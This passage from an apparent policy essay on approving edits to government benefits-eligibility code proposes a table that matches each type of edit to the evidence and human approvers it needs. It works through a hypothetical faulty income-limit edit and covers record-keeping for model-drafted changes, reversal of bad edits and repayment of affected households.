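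Few benefit recipients have time to read code, so vendors and well-funded groups could dominate such a review. Publishing worked examples of who gains and who loses would help, and legal aid groups could check them. A comment period also takes weeks, so for an urgent edit the review could follow the release. Publication can work, since the French researchers found the error in OpenFisca's family benefits because they could read its code. According to Digital Government Hub, no US government agency publishes its eligibility code. Texas once refused to release its benefits system's data model, saying it would reveal confidential client information. Citron replies that the rules themselves contain no client data.

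Automatic approval suits updates that arrive in large numbers on fixed dates, such as January's tax thresholds, because people get bored checking these and miss typing errors. But a program can't tell whether an amendment that looks like a new number also contains a saving provision. The solution is to have a person decide whether an amendment qualifies for automatic approval before any edit implementing it goes through that way. That person also takes responsibility for the result, which a model can't do.

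No single approver does well on every criterion, so for most edits the policy owner and a lawyer should both sign off, and an auditor should check a sample afterwards.

### Matching the approval to the edit

We developed the scheme in the table below from the evidence on tests, proofs and reviewers and the legal points above. No law prescribes it, and no agency appears to have tried it as a whole.

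| Type of edit | Evidence before release | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the code, with no change in the law | A proof or a full caseload run in which no result changes | Lead programmer, or automatic after a proof |
| New value and date, with nothing else in the amendment | Two separate readings of the official source, and payment changes that match a written prediction | Automatic if everything matches, otherwise the policy owner |
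| Correction of an error where the law is clear | A test from the statute that the old code fails, a count of people affected and a repayment plan | Policy owner and a lawyer |
| New formula, exception or saving provision | Withheld tests for every clause, a caseload run and a check that any new facts reach the engine | Policy owner and a lawyer |
| Choice between reasonable readings | Worked cases from two lawyers and written reasons | Senior lawyer and policy owner, who publish the choice |
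| Fixed rule in place of judgment, or removal of a lawful option | A record that the agency has completed the procedure for making the rule | Nobody until then, after which the policy owner and a lawyer |
| No edit proposed after an amendment | Test cases from the amended section, run on the existing code | Policy owner and a lawyer, who confirm that the code can stay as it is |

The last row addresses the failure in Australia, where nobody proposed an edit after "must" became "may". If an edit fits more than one row, it needs the evidence from all of them. An agency might also require a senior signature for any edit that affects more than a certain number of people, since even a rule as simple as Australia's four-week deadline did great damage.

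Requiring two signatures need not take much staff time. Suppose an agency makes 200 edits a year, of which 140 are new values that take a person half an hour each to approve, and the other 60 take 12 hours each. The total is 790 hours, or roughly half of one employee's year. Approving the 140 new values automatically would save only 70 of those hours. Automatic approval is therefore mainly useful for releasing updates quickly, and an agency that distrusts it loses little by having a person approve everything.

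### Approving the change to the invented benefit

The faulty edit to the invented benefit adds one dated value. Software that sorts edits by the lines they change will treat this one as a simple update and may release it automatically. Both readings of the official source would confirm the $1,800 limit and the 1 October date. A prediction based only on the new limit would also match the caseload run.

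The agency should instead sort edits by what the amendment says. A lawyer who reads the amendment will find the clause about current recipients and put the edit in the row for saving provisions. The policy owner then predicts that no current recipient will lose anything on 1 October, but in the caseload run there are 4,000 cases where one does.

The household that the agency approved on 28 September but first paid on 3 October needs a separate decision. Two lawyers write down whether it counts as a current recipient and why, and the agency publishes its choice in the caseworkers' manual. If the reading seems to go beyond the statute, the lawyers also have to consider whether the agency must invite comments first.

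The engine may not have the review dates it needs by 1 October. If the approver releases the new limit anyway, current recipients will lose money. Keeping the old limit for everyone would mean paying new applicants who don't qualify. If only about 150 people with incomes between the two limits apply each month, caseworkers can decide those applications by hand until the data arrive. The approver needs to know this before signing, so programmers should report missing data as well as test results.

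### Records

While researching her article, Citron asked Colorado for the decision tables in its benefits system and the related notes. She received corrections to the tables but no notes explaining the programmers' reasoning, so she couldn't tell whether the question about beggars came from a programmer or a policy official. An agency that uses a model can lose the reasoning behind an edit even more easily, because the conversation that led to it may disappear when someone closes the session.

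For each edit, the agency should keep:

- the legal text and guidance that the model received, with their dates;
- the instructions, the name and version of the model, and its draft and explanation;
- the interpretive choices, with the reasons for each;
- the tests, predictions and results, including any failures that someone explained away;
- the names of the approvers and any objections.

OMB has a similar requirement for high-impact AI. The independent reviewer's comments must go into the impact assessment and to the official who accepts the risk. Saving the model's explanation is useful, but it doesn't replace the approver's own reasons.

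Each payment also needs a record of the code version and the facts that produced the amount, such as the household's income and its last review date. Citron found that the systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record. Without one, an agency that discovers a faulty edit may not know whom the edit harmed.

### Reversing an edit and repaying people

Suppose the agency releases the faulty edit and discovers the missing saving provision on 30 November. Restoring the old code would help current recipients, but the agency would also pay new applicants who no longer qualify, and it could undo later edits. The agency should first stop the code from ending anyone else's benefit, then release a corrected edit that applies from 1 October and recalculate every payment since then.

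The recalculation also raises the legal question of whether to assume that reviews would have gone ahead as usual. If they had, about 333 of the 4,000 households would have lost the old limit in October, and the agency would owe $720,000 for October and $660,000 for November. But the agency had already closed these cases, so it probably didn't review them, and the saving provision protects a household until its next review. On that reading, the agency owes all 4,000 households for both months, or $1.44 million.

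A household that lost its benefit in October might have reapplied. If the engine records the new application as a review, the corrected code will deny the household its November payment. Whoever approves the repair should therefore check how the faulty edit affected the records as well as the payments.

The agency should repay people without waiting for them to file a claim. Federal SNAP rules require this when a state's error deprived a household of benefits, but they generally limit repayment to the 12 months before someone reported or discovered the error. Under such a limit, a person who lost $180 a month for three years before anyone noticed would recover $2,160 of the $6,480. Late discovery can therefore make part of the loss permanent, which is another reason to check edits after release.

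Overpayments caused by an edit are harder to correct fairly than underpayments, because recipients may have spent the money in good faith. SNAP rules generally require states to claim overpayments back even when the agency caused them. Where the law allows it, an agency should waive debts that its own code created, since the recipients had no way to check the calculation.

The notice to each household should state which rule the code applied wrongly, the months affected, the facts used in the new calculation, the amount due and how to appeal. Saying only that the agency has "updated its system" would leave people in the position of TennCare's enrollees, who couldn't tell from their letters which category the software had put them in.

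Hearing officers need the same information. Citron warns that they tend to assume the computer is right. If the agency gives them a list of recent edits and known faults, an officer hearing an appeal about a payment that stopped on 1 October can check whether the income limit changed that day. If several similar appeals come soon after a release, the approver should look at the edit again.
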